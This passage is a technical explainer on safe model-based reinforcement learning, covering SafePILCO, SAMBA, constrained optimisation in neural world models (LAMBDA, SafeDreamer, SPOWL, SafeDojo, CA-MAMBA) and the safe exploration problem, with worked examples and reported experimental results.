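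The product can therefore be far too pessimistic but only slightly too optimistic, and near the threshold the optimistic error almost disappears. Since $1-q \le -\ln q$, the true risk satisfies

$$P(\text{unsafe episode}) \;\le\; \sum_t (1-q_t) \;\le\; -\sum_t \ln q_t \;=\; -\ln Q$$

A policy that just passes with $Q = 0.9$ has a risk of at most 10.5% instead of 10%, however the steps depend on each other. With $Q = 0.95$ the bound is 5.1%. The product's main drawback is that it rejects good policies. To pass at 0.9 over 25 steps, a policy needs an average $q_t$ of about 0.996, even if its unsafe steps all fall in the same few episodes.

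All this assumes that each $q_t$ is right, which is much less certain. Suppose the model predicts that the trolley stays at 0.8 metres for 25 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mark is four standard deviations away, so the product gives a risk of 0.08%. If the true standard deviation is 0.1 and the trolley stays in one place throughout, the risk is 2.3%. Moment matching can cause such errors because it cannot represent distributions that split into separate peaks, and it treats the model's error as independent at each step. Deisenroth and Rasmussen acknowledged in 2011 that this could understate the uncertainty, though their simulations suggested that the predictions were usually not overconfident.

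The check also stops at the end of the predicted episode, so, like a short rollout, it can miss a crash that has become unavoidable but has not happened by then. The designer has to make the episode long enough to include the crash.

### Raising and lowering the weight on safety

During the search, SafePILCO maximises a weighted sum of return and safety:

$$J(\theta) = R(\theta) + \xi\, Q(\theta)$$

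The gradient of $R$ comes from PILCO. For $Q$, the product rule gives

$$\frac{dQ}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{dq_t}{d\theta} \prod_{j \ne t} q_j$$

where $dq_t/d\theta$ again follows from the derivatives of the mean and covariance. This gradient is weakest where the agent needs it most. If a policy has a 1% chance of being safe at each of three steps, the factor in front of each of those three derivatives is at most 0.0001, so the agent gets little indication of how to improve.

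Once the search stops, the agent calculates $Q$ again. If $Q$ is not above $1-\varepsilon$, the agent does not run the policy, but multiplies $\xi$ by 1.5 and searches again. Otherwise, it runs the policy. If $Q$ is also above a second, higher limit, the agent treats the policy as overcautious and multiplies $\xi$ by 0.75 for the next round.

In the trolley example, the hurried policy has a return of 70 and a 0.9 probability of staying short of the mark, while the careful policy has a return of 60 and never passes it. The careful policy has the higher $J$ only if $\xi$ exceeds 100. Suppose the designer requires a probability of at least 0.95 and starts with $\xi = 40$. At 40, 60 and 90, the search returns the hurried policy and the check rejects it. At 135, the search returns the careful policy, which passes the check and runs on the trolley. The agent has found a sufficient weight without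 passing the mark, because the three rejected policies ran only in the model.

Polymenakos recommends starting with a high $\xi$ and lowering it once the model has more data, so that the first policies are cautious. He considered more refined ways of balancing the two goals but expected little gain from them, since the search finds only a local optimum and the model is inaccurate. He also states that the check guarantees safety only according to the current GP.

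### Two cars at a junction

The main test is a simulation in which the agent accelerates or brakes one of two cars approaching a junction. A collision occurs if both cars are within a set distance of the junction, for example 10 metres, at once. Polymenakos and colleagues trained 48 times with up to 15 trials each and tolerated a risk of 10% per trial. They compared SafePILCO with PILCO plus a fixed penalty. The task loss measures driving performance alone, and lower is better.

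| Method | Collisions | Trials | Collisions per trial | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, weight 1 | 614 | 720 | 85% | 5.06 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 32 | 720 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 20 | 81 | 720 | 11% | 9.96 |
| SafePILCO | 30 | 526 | 5.7% | 8.89 |

SafePILCO's collision rate stayed below the tolerated 10% but was slightly higher than that of the best fixed penalty weight, 10. Its advantage is that it did not require finding that weight first. Trying the three fixed weights caused 727 collisions, which would rule out such tuning on a real road. SafePILCO also drove somewhat better than the policies trained with the two heavier penalties.

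A smaller comparison separates the effect of the check from the effect of adjusting the weight in both directions. All versions used the same smooth penalty during the search. With a fixed weight of 5, there were 36 collisions in 240 trials. With the check added and the weight raised after each rejection, there were none in 138 trials. Allowing the weight to fall again resulted in one collision in 97 trials and almost the same task loss (14.51 against 14.45), so lowering the weight did not visibly help when it started at 5. When the weight started at 10, the full method had two collisions in 138 trials and a loss of 12.66, while a fixed weight of 10 had none in 240 trials and a loss of 13.31. Most of the improvement over a badly chosen weight therefore seems to come from the check.

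### Easier targets for the search

The check needs the probability $Q$, but the search can use any substitute that leads to a policy that passes. Polymenakos and colleagues tried the smooth penalty near the danger, the logarithm $\sum_t \ln q_t$, and the plain sum $\sum_t q_t$. The logarithm looks promising in theory because the same policy maximizes it and the product, and its gradient does not vanish when several $q_t$ are small. Each version had 32 training runs and at most 480 trials.

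| Safety term in the search | Collisions | Trials | Task loss | Runs without a usable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product $Q$ | 12 | 327 | 8.75 | 0 |
| Smooth penalty | 8 | 412 | 9.19 | 0 |
| Logarithm of $Q$ | 4 | 166 | 8.78 | 4 |
| Sum of $q_t$ | 11 | 315 | 9.28 | 6 |

The logarithm did not make the search easier. It failed to produce an acceptable policy in 4 of 32 runs, and the sum failed in 6. The smooth penalty had the lowest collision rate per trial, at 1.9%, and the product had the highest, at 3.7%, but with so few collisions, this order could be due to chance. The researchers preferred the product because it matches the requirement directly. Yet their results for the next two tasks are labelled as using the sum, which failed most often here.

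A run that never finds an acceptable policy is safe but useless, like the one in the main junction experiment that ended without a trial. Polymenakos shows one run in which the check rejected 20 policies in a row and another in which it rejected five before it began to accept them. Sometimes no safe policy exists, but he considers a lack of data the more common cause. With too little data, the model's predictions are so uncertain that even a good policy appears risky, and the agent cannot run the policy that would supply the missing data. Adjusting the weight $\xi$ cannot solve this problem, because it changes which policy the search prefers but not how uncertain the model is.

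### Heating two rooms

The second task uses a simulator based on measurements from a building at Oxford. Two rooms share one air supply. The first room starts at 15°C and the second at 20°C, and both should end at 20°C without the second going above 20.5°C. Rapidly heating the first room overheats the second. The GP has seven state variables, including wall temperatures, and learns from 72 hours of initial data. Each of the ten training runs then has five 12-hour episodes.

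Plain PILCO broke the limit in an average of 4.5 of the five episodes. SafePILCO never broke it, and its typical temperature error was 0.95 degrees, almost the same as plain PILCO's 0.94. A hand-tuned fixed penalty also prevented violations, but the error rose to 1.24 degrees.

Fifty episodes without a violation show only, by the 3/n rule, that the violation rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence, while the tolerated risk was 5%. Confirming a rate below 5% would have taken 59 such episodes. The episodes also come from only ten training runs, so up to 26% of runs could still produce a violation. The researchers returned to the task in *SafePILCO* (Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues, 2020), a paper on their software, and again recorded no violations, this time starting from 48 hours of data. However, the system is easy for moment matching because its dynamics and controller are both linear,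 so a Gaussian prediction stays Gaussian.

### The swimmer

The simulated swimmer is a harder test. It has three links and two motorised joints, and it earns reward for moving forward through a thick fluid. Without a limit on the joint angles, the agent often learned to bend the first joint with full force in a single paddling stroke. This earned a quick reward but left the swimmer stuck, sometimes with a motor still pushing at full force, which could damage the joint on a real robot.

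With a tolerated risk of 10%, SafePILCO broke the angle limit in an average of 1.0 of the ten episodes after the random start, compared with 7.4 with the light fixed penalty and 0.3 with the heavy one. SafePILCO's best return was 7.6, compared with 10.6 with the light penalty and 4.8 with the heavy one.

One episode in ten was unsafe, which is exactly the permitted rate, but the ten training runs varied so much that the true average could be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. Each unsafe episode had about three unsafe steps on average. When violations cluster like this, the product of the $q_t$ should overestimate the risk, so policies that pass the check at 10% should violate the limit in less than 10% of episodes. If the measured rate is close to the true one, the individual $q_t$ were probably too high, which suggests an error in the GP or the Gaussian approximation.

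In the software paper, the swimmer broke a 95-degree limit only 0.4 times on average per training run of at most 12 episodes. The tolerated risk was 20%, twice as high as before, and the check blocked an average of 1.1 episodes per run.

### Where the method applies

SafePILCO has to observe the full state. In the original heating benchmark, the agent can observe only one of the seven variables, so Polymenakos and colleagues gave their agent access to all of them. This would not be possible in a building with a single thermometer. Polymenakos found that a little measurement noise can help the computation, but performance falls as the noise grows.

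The GP also assumes smooth dynamics, so it is poorly suited to robots that make and break contact with the ground. If the system can start from very different states, a single Gaussian represents them poorly and the gradients become uninformative. The software's pendulum test required narrowing the range of starting positions. The safety requirement applies to the episode as a whole, so the designer cannot demand more certainty at critical moments.

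All SafePILCO experiments were run in simulation, with at most eight state variables. PILCO had run on real hardware years earlier, but running a safe version on a physical machine remained future work. SafePILCO's biggest assumption is that the GP's variance is reliable. Polymenakos says he did not try to bound the model's actual error, which would require further assumptions about the real system.

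### SAMBA: sampled episodes and a limit on the worst cases

*SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues, 2022) keeps PILCO's loop and GP model but drops moment matching. It samples whole trajectories from the GP and improves a neural-network policy by standard policy gradients. This removes the need for a Gaussian prediction, a box-shaped danger zone or a reward with a convenient formula, but it replaces PILCO's exact gradient with a noisy one.

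SAMBA limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of an episode's total safety cost $L$, while minimising the task loss $C$ and rewarding informative exploration $\zeta$:

$$\min_\pi\; \lambda\,\mathbb E[C] - (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E[\zeta] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) \le d$$

The experiments used $\lambda = 0.9$. The exploration term deals with a problem that SafePILCO leaves alone. A common way to explore is to visit states where the model is most uncertain, but a careful agent has the least data about dangerous states, so its curiosity would lead it straight to them. SAMBA instead measures how much its prediction at an input $z$ would change if one of its $n$ past data points were missing:

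$$\zeta(z) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(f(z) \mid D_{\text{without } i})\,\big\|\,p(f(z) \mid D)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two distributions. Far from all the data, removing one point changes nothing, so the score there is zero and the agent gains nothing by going. This keeps the agent away from danger only if most of its data come from safe regions. The CVaR constraint is meant to ensure this, but cannot do so for the initial random data.

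The researchers tested SAMBA on five simulated tasks. In one, the agent balances a double pendulum on a cart and has to avoid a range of angles:

| Agent | Steps in the real task | Safety cost in training | Unsafe steps in 10,000 test steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, with a limit on expected cost | 1,000,000 | 65,000 | 1,000 |
| GP model, no safety constraint | 6,000 | 97 | 7,100 |
| SAMBA without active exploration | 6,000 | 62 | 1,200 |
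| SAMBA | 5,000 | 52 | 850 |

The model-free agent here is a constrained version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Nearly all the reduction in training cost comes from the GP, because the agent takes 200 times fewer actions and so has far fewer chances to do harm. Even without the constraint, the GP agent's training cost was less than 1/600 of the model-free agent's. The constraint matters much more for the finished policy, since the GP agent trained without it spent most of the test in the unsafe region.

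SAMBA was the only agent to meet the CVaR limit on both this task and a robot-arm task. Without active exploration, it missed the limit on both. The comparison somewhat favours SAMBA, because the constrained model-free agents were trained to limit expected cost rather than CVaR.

SAMBA's final policies still spent between 8.5% and 15% of test steps in the unsafe region across the five tasks, and on one task two of the model-free methods had fewer violations. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues point out that a CVaR limit does not forbid violations, and that they accepted some during learning to avoid strong assumptions about the dynamics. SAMBA has no equivalent of SafePILCO's check, so a policy that violates the limit even in the model's simulations can still run. Like moment matching, it also treats model errors at different steps as independent, so the simulated worst cases are too mild when an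 error persists. The researchers expect the cautious exploration to hold the agent back on complicated tasks, such as a humanoid learning to stand and then run.

### GP policy search in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has kept PILCO's idea of differentiating through the model while replacing its single Gaussian. MC-PILCO, the version in *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), represents the predicted distribution by a cloud of simulated states, or particles. That paper applies it to a double pendulum with fewer motors than joints. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Non-Linear Trajectory Optimization* (2025) explains how to get a gradient from random samples. The program writes each particle's next state as

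$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \mu_n(z_t) + s_n(z_t)\,\epsilon_t$$

where $z_t$ is the state and action together, $s_n$ is the standard deviation of the GP's prediction, and $\epsilon_t$ is a standard normal random number. Once the program has drawn the random numbers, the whole trajectory is an ordinary differentiable function of the policy's parameters. This version of the gradient works with any kernel and any differentiable policy, and the particles can split into separate groups where moment matching would merge them. Because every step has its own random number, though, persistent model errors still average out.

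MC-PILCO trains the policy to minimise an expected total loss, so a designer who wants the system to avoid an obstacle must again choose a penalty. Its developers have worked on robustness to disturbances instead. For a robotics competition described in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025), they simulated perturbations while optimising the policy. This trains the policy to recover from pushes but does not limit how often it may fail.

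Moment matching is still used in safe reinforcement learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses PILCO's formulas for the mean and covariance, almost unchanged, in a shield that intervenes while the agent is acting.

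## Constrained training inside neural world models

SafePILCO and SAMBA learn from a few measured state variables, which suits Gaussian processes. A robot that relies on camera images needs a neural world model, a learned simulator that generates imagined episodes. The robot's designer can state the safety requirement as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) and let the policy exceed its cost budget in these episodes instead of on the real robot. This requires a method for solving constrained problems and a model that predicts costs accurately.

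### Putting a price on cost

The usual method charges the agent a price for each unit of cost. The price $\lambda$ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the agent maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected cost and $d$ the budget. After each improvement of the policy, the agent also adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

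The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, a high final value means the agent gives up a lot of return to reduce the cost.

The trolley shows why the price tends to oscillate. If the agent again mixes the hurried and careful policies, using the hurried one with probability $p$, its return is $60 + 10p$ and its cost is $0.1p$. The best mix for a budget of 0.05 was $p = 0.5$. But at any price below 100 the hurried policy alone scores best, and at any price above 100 the careful one does. An agent that always picks the best policy for the current price therefore jumps between the two. Small steps do not help. If $p$ and $\lambda$ both change gradually, then

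$$\dot p = 10 - 0.1\lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = 0.1p - 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ddot p = -0.01\,(p - 0.5)$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. When the Lagrange multiplier reaches its correct value of 100, $p$ is at an extreme of its oscillation and the cost is furthest from the budget, so the multiplier overshoots. The policy's cost exceeds the budget for half of every cycle.

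A PID controller, a standard engineering tool, sets the Lagrange multiplier from the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The plain rule uses only the accumulated excess. Including the current excess with weight $K$ adds the term $-0.01K\dot p$ to the equation, which acts as friction, as $k_2$ does in the trolley's policy. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, credit this version with solving the oscillation near the limit.

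The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(J_C - d)^2$ instead. With a starting Lagrange multiplier of 0 and $\mu = 10{,}000$, the trolley's best choice is $p = 0.6$, which still exceeds the cost budget by 0.01. This excess raises the multiplier by $\mu \times 0.01 = 100$, and the next choice is exactly 0.5. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) uses this method because the original problem changes abruptly where a policy crosses the budget, which makes gradient-based optimisation hard.

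### Trust regions and log barriers

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, tries to keep every new policy within budget. From the current policy $\pi_k$ it solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E[A_R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb E[A_C]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

The *advantages* $A_R$ and $A_C$ measure how much more reward or cost an action leads to than the current policy $\pi_k$ does on average. The agent estimates them in states that $\pi_k$ visits, so they are reliable only for policies similar to $\pi_k$. The last condition therefore keeps the new policy in a *trust region* around $\pi_k$.

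Under CPO's theory, a new policy can exceed the budget by up to $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, this bound is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. In tests by As and colleagues, CPO ended training over budget on all six Safety Gym tasks.

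A *log barrier* makes the budget impossible to cross by small steps:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + \eta \log\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big)$$

The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. For the trolley, the solution is $p = 0.5 - 0.1\eta$, so the agent earns 64 at a cost of 0.04 with $\eta = 1$, and 64.9 at a cost of 0.049 with $\eta = 0.1$. Lowering $\eta$ lets the agent approach the optimum while staying within the budget, but it has to start within the budget because the logarithm is undefined at $p = 0.8$.

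| Method | Policies within budget during training? | Needs a safe starting policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplier | No, the cost swings around the budget | No |
| PID or augmented Lagrangian | No, but the swings are smaller | No |
| CPO | Roughly, with a loose bound on the excess | No, but it must first reduce the cost |
| Log barrier | Yes, if steps are short and cost estimates correct | Yes |

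An intermediate policy that is over budget harms nobody inside a world model. However, the agent still has to run some policies on the real system to collect data, and the methods that use a multiplier do not first check whether those policies are within budget.

### SMBPO: a penalty large enough for imminent danger

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* also builds an algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), on its formula for a sufficient penalty, given earlier. The designer lists only the unsafe states, not the earlier states from which the agent can no longer avoid them. The number of steps $H$ in the formula has to cover the time it takes to get from one of these earlier states to an unsafe one. A trolley that accelerates at full force from the zero mark can no longer stop in time once it is just beyond 0.5 metres. It then enters the unsafe region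 within about a second, so $H$ is about 10.

The theory uses a model that predicts a set of possible next states $\hat T(s,a)$, and judges each action by the worst of them:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

If the set always contains the true next state, this $Q$ never overestimates an action's value. With a large enough penalty, no unsafe action can then have a $Q$ as high as $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the least the agent could earn by staying safe forever. So if any action reaches that value, the action with the highest $Q$ is safe. Far from the data, the predicted set is large and there may be no such action, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee safety.

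The working algorithm departs from this proof. It averages over the predictions of an ensemble of neural networks, because using the worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore. It sets the penalty from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, and trains the policy on imagined rollouts of ten steps. On four simulated running robots, with five training runs each, SMBPO earned similar or better returns than model-free safe methods, with far fewer falls and other violations. The same algorithm without the penalty learned about as fast but had more violations. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning.

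The robots' dynamics were deterministic. In a suggested extension to random dynamics, even a safe action may lead to disaster with probability up to $p$, and an unsafe one leads to disaster within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. A sufficient penalty then exists only if $q\gamma^H > p$. The paper reports no tests of this extension.

### LAMBDA: optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

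LAMBDA, the algorithm of As and colleagues, replaces the fixed penalty with an augmented Lagrangian and learns from camera images using a recurrent latent model. It keeps an approximate probability distribution over the model's weights rather than a single set. To evaluate a policy, it samples five models from this distribution, simulates 15 steps in each, and takes the highest estimate of return and the highest estimate of cost. If the five cost estimates are 10, 14, 18, 22 and 31, LAMBDA uses 31 and treats the policy as exceeding a budget of 25, even though the average is 19.

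Even if the distribution over models is correct, the true model would give a higher cost than all five sampled models about one time in six, so the highest sampled cost is not a true worst case. Still, the approach worked better than averaging over the models, which led to less safe policies with lower returns and failed on the button-pressing task.

LAMBDA met the budget of 25 on all six tasks after 1 or 2 million steps, with final costs between 9.1 and 23.1. The model-free methods trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million for a four-legged robot. But during training, LAMBDA averaged 36 unsafe steps per thousand, and more than 25 per thousand on five of the six tasks. The researchers acknowledge that satisfying the constraint during learning remains an open question.

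### SafeDreamer, step by step

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, aimed for almost no cost at all. They describe versions that plan during operation and one that trains a policy entirely in imagination. The training version works as follows:

1. Run random actions and store the images, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Draw 64 recorded sequences of 16 steps. Train the world model to reconstruct the images and predict the rewards and costs.
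3. Encode the sequences into latent states. From each one, let the policy act for 15 steps inside the model. One round produces about 15,000 imagined steps.
4. Estimate the return and the cost that follow from each imagined state.
5. Train two *critics*, networks that predict these long-run totals from a single state.
6. Improve the policy and update the price.
7. Run the policy on the real task for one episode, add the data, and return to step 2.

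The cost estimate in step 4 combines predicted costs with the cost critic $V_C$, working backwards from the last imagined state:

$$\hat C_t = c_t + \gamma\big[(1-\kappa)\,V_C(s_{t+1}) + \kappa\,\hat C_{t+1}\big], \qquad \hat C_{\text{last}} = V_C(s_{\text{last}})$$

The experiments used $\gamma = 0.997$ and $\kappa = 0.95$. Each decision lasts four simulator steps, so the imagined episode covers 60 of the task's 1,000 steps. The critic's estimates have to account for any danger beyond that.

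In step 6 the policy maximises its estimated return plus a bonus for varied actions, minus a safety term $\Psi$. With $\Delta = \hat C - d$,

$$\Psi = \begin{cases} \lambda_k\Delta + \tfrac{\mu_k}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \lambda_k + \mu_k\Delta \ge 0 \\[2pt] -\lambda_k^2/(2\mu_k) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\; \lambda_k + \mu_k\Delta)$$

The second case is constant, so a policy comfortably within budget receives no further push towards caution. $\Delta$ is computed entirely from the model and also sets the Lagrange multiplier, so if the model underestimates cost, the multiplier will be too low as well.

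On five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, this version earned rewards similar to LAMBDA's with 94.3% less cost. Both had a cost budget of 2 instead of the usual 25. Huang and colleagues did not set the budget to zero for the planning versions because the cost model predicts small positive costs even in safe states, so no plan would have met it.

Constraining the agent reduced its reward more on some tasks than on others. In a car-racing game where skidding counts as a cost, SafeDreamer reduced the average cost from 580 to 0.04 compared with the unconstrained Dreamer agent, while the reward fell only from 775 to 763. On a simulated racetrack with barriers, it reduced the cost from 56 to 0.4, but the reward fell from 32 to 25.

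### Plans that must beat the policy: SPOWL

Latyshev and colleagues' algorithm, SPOWL, compares plans with the current policy instead of a fixed cost limit. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the cost critic predicts high costs for every plan. A strict limit would then reject every plan and the agent would hardly explore, while a loose limit would allow many violations. In SPOWL, a three-step plan qualifies if its predicted return is at least the policy's average and its predicted cost is no higher than the policy's average. Before acting, the agent checks return and cost again, and uses the policy's action if the plan's is worse on either. More than 60% of actions came from plans.

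The table gives return and cost per episode after 5 million steps on four of the seven tasks. TD-MPC2 is an unconstrained agent with a similar world model.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | CPO, budget 25 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, easier course | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 19.2 / 31.0 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| Simple robot, harder course | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 3.2 / 26.1 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
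| Car | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 21.6 / 25.6 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| Four-legged robot | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |

SafeDreamer's zero cost on the last three tasks is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that stands still also has zero cost. The comparison somewhat favours SPOWL, because all agents received lidar and body measurements instead of images, the input SafeDreamer is best known for using.

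SPOWL is much safer after training than during it. The four-legged robot averaged 29 unsafe steps per thousand during training, or about 143,000 in total, compared with 0.3 per episode at the end. Latyshev and colleagues say these early violations are the main obstacle to using the method on real machines.

### SafeDojo: robot policies that follow instructions

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "move the bowl", and outputs robot movements. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains one as a policy inside a video world model, with obstacles near the objects the robot has to handle. For each scene, the policy proposes 16 attempts, and the world model generates a video of each. One network scores task progress from the frames. Another uses the world model's latent state and the proposed actions to predict the probability of hitting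 an obstacle at each step.

The agent compares the attempts with one another instead of training a critic. It rescales the 16 rewards and the 16 costs separately to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and gives each attempt the score

$$\hat A = \hat A_{\text{reward}} - \lambda\,\hat A_{\text{cost}}$$

An attempt's cost is the average contact probability over its 16 most dangerous steps. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises when the group's mean cost exceeds 0.2. This limit is loose, because an attempt with a contact probability of 1 for three steps and 0 otherwise has a cost of only 3/16, or about 0.19.

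| Policy | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, copied from safe demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| SafeVLA, constrained but model-free | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| WMPO, trained in a world model without a constraint | 60.6% | 44.9% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% |

These are averages over four groups of simulated tasks. SafeDojo still hit something in about one in six of the episodes it completed, even though the predicted cost at the end of training was only half the budget. With obstacles in new positions, its lead over SafeVLA shrank to an eighth of a percentage point. *SafeDojo* also reports a modest number of trials on five real-robot tasks, where its 70% safe completion rate was the best of the methods tested.

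Adjusting the penalty weight automatically did not remove the need to tune its starting value. On one task, the safe completion rate was 38% with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time to correct a bad starting weight.

### When the policy exploits the model's errors

Even random errors cause model bias when the agent compares many policies. Suppose 20 policies all have a true cost of 1, and the model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the 20 predictions will be about 0.07 on average. The agent would choose that policy because it looks almost harmless, although it is no safer than the others. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that follows errors through six stages, from data collection to updating the model. It warns that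 a policy can keep such biases even when the finished agent no longer uses the model.

LAMBDA's pessimism, short rollouts and SPOWL's fallback to its policy reduce the problem, but none of them compares the imagined cost with the real cost.

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, do make that comparison, for teams of agents that share a cost budget. They prove that the gap between real and imagined cost has exactly two sources. In simplified notation,

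$$J_C - \hat J_C = \mathbb E_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_t \underbrace{(c_t - \hat c_t)}_{\text{wrong cost}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb E_{P}[\hat V_C(s_{t+1})] - \mathbb E_{\hat P}[\hat V_C(s_{t+1})]\big)}_{\text{wrong next state}}\Big]$$

where $P$ is the true dynamics, $\hat P$ the model, and $\hat V_C$ the remaining cost that the model predicts. The average runs over states that the real system visits. If the model underestimates cost by just 0.01 per step and is otherwise perfect, a policy with an imagined cost of 25 over 1,000 steps really costs 35.

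Their algorithm, CA-MAMBA, therefore trains the policy on imagined costs but sets the penalty weight on those costs using the cost of real episodes. The weight keeps rising until the real cost meets the budget, even if the model underestimates all costs by the same factor. But this correction comes only after the agent has incurred the excess cost, and the agent still relies on the model to tell which actions are dangerous.

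In simulated StarCraft battles where losing a unit counts as a cost, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than two model-free methods in 23 of 24 settings when all three had the same amount of interaction. The better model-free method typically needed 10 to 20 times as much interaction to match it. But CA-MAMBA met only 5 of the 12 cost limits that allowed some losses, and no method met a limit of zero.

The weight of the penalty on losses seems to be part of the difficulty. In one battle, Shmueli and Shperberg fixed this weight so that losses counted as much as reward. The resulting agents had less than half the losses of an agent that ignored them, and they won more often. At five times that weight, the agents avoided combat and never won.

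### When the data contain few accidents

Most recorded steps are safe. If 1% are unsafe, a cost model that labels every step safe is right 99% of the time, but a policy trained with it gets no penalty for unsafe actions. The imbalance grows as the agent improves, because it has fewer accidents.

LAMBDA and SafeDreamer both give unsafe examples more weight when they train the cost model. In SafeDreamer's tests, a higher weight seemed to help reduce the cost. The extra weight also inflates the predicted risk. With a weight of 10, a model that should predict 1% predicts about 9%, so the agent is more cautious than its nominal budget implies.

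Extra weight cannot help with accidents that are missing from the data. SafeDojo avoids this problem by training its world model on 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions. The real robots contributed only safe demonstrations. This approach works if a good simulator exists for the collisions that matter. The labels record only whether contact occurred, so a light touch counts the same as a hard blow.

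### When the latent state leaves out the hazard

A latent state can contain everything needed to predict reward but omit information needed for safety. Wang and colleagues note that two histories may be equivalent for reward but differ in a variable that determines whether an action is safe. For example, a trolley with a cool motor earns the same reward as one whose motor is about to burn out, until the motor fails.

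*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated the problem with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter trained on ordinary camera images failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also used a thermal camera succeeded every time. The ordinary images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for thermal images. The gap in plain accuracy was much smaller, at 87% against 97%, because most images showed safe wax.

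In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could detect a spill but could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. Across 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

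For the wax, Kim and colleagues use thermal images only during training, so that the latent state represents temperature even if the finished robot has just an ordinary camera. For the rice, they adjust the controller's caution according to how often the model's failure predictions are wrong. Both methods made the arm safer but more conservative, because a robot that can't tell a full bottle from an empty one has to treat some empty bottles as full.

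A simpler precaution is to train the world model to predict cost, as LAMBDA, SafeDreamer, SPOWL and CA-MAMBA do, because otherwise nothing in its training rewards representing hazards. It is less clear whether the model should also reconstruct its observations. When Huang and colleagues removed image reconstruction from SafeDreamer, the cost stopped falling. When Latyshev and colleagues added reconstruction to SPOWL, safety did not improve and the reward dropped. The difference may be due to the inputs, since SPOWL's lidar data encodes hazards directly, whereas SafeDreamer must infer them from pixels.

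## Exploring outward from policies known to be safe

LAMBDA and SPOWL both ended up with safe policies, but they broke safety limits many times while learning. If one mistake can ruin a machine, the agent has to be safe from its first trial. A more cautious family of methods starts from a policy, or a few states, that an engineer already knows to be safe. The agent then explores outward only as far as its data justify.

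### The safe exploration problem

Safe exploration is one of the research problems listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls commonly cited. Exploring means taking actions that do not look best on current information so that the agent can learn from them. It is dangerous because the agent does not know what those actions will do, and a bad one can destroy it or leave it stuck. Common exploration rules ignore this danger and either pick actions at random or assume that anything untried is good. More systematic exploration can be even worse, because a robot that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that moves at random.

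Engineers often get around the problem by hard-coding an escape, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that anyone could list every way an agent running a power grid could fail.

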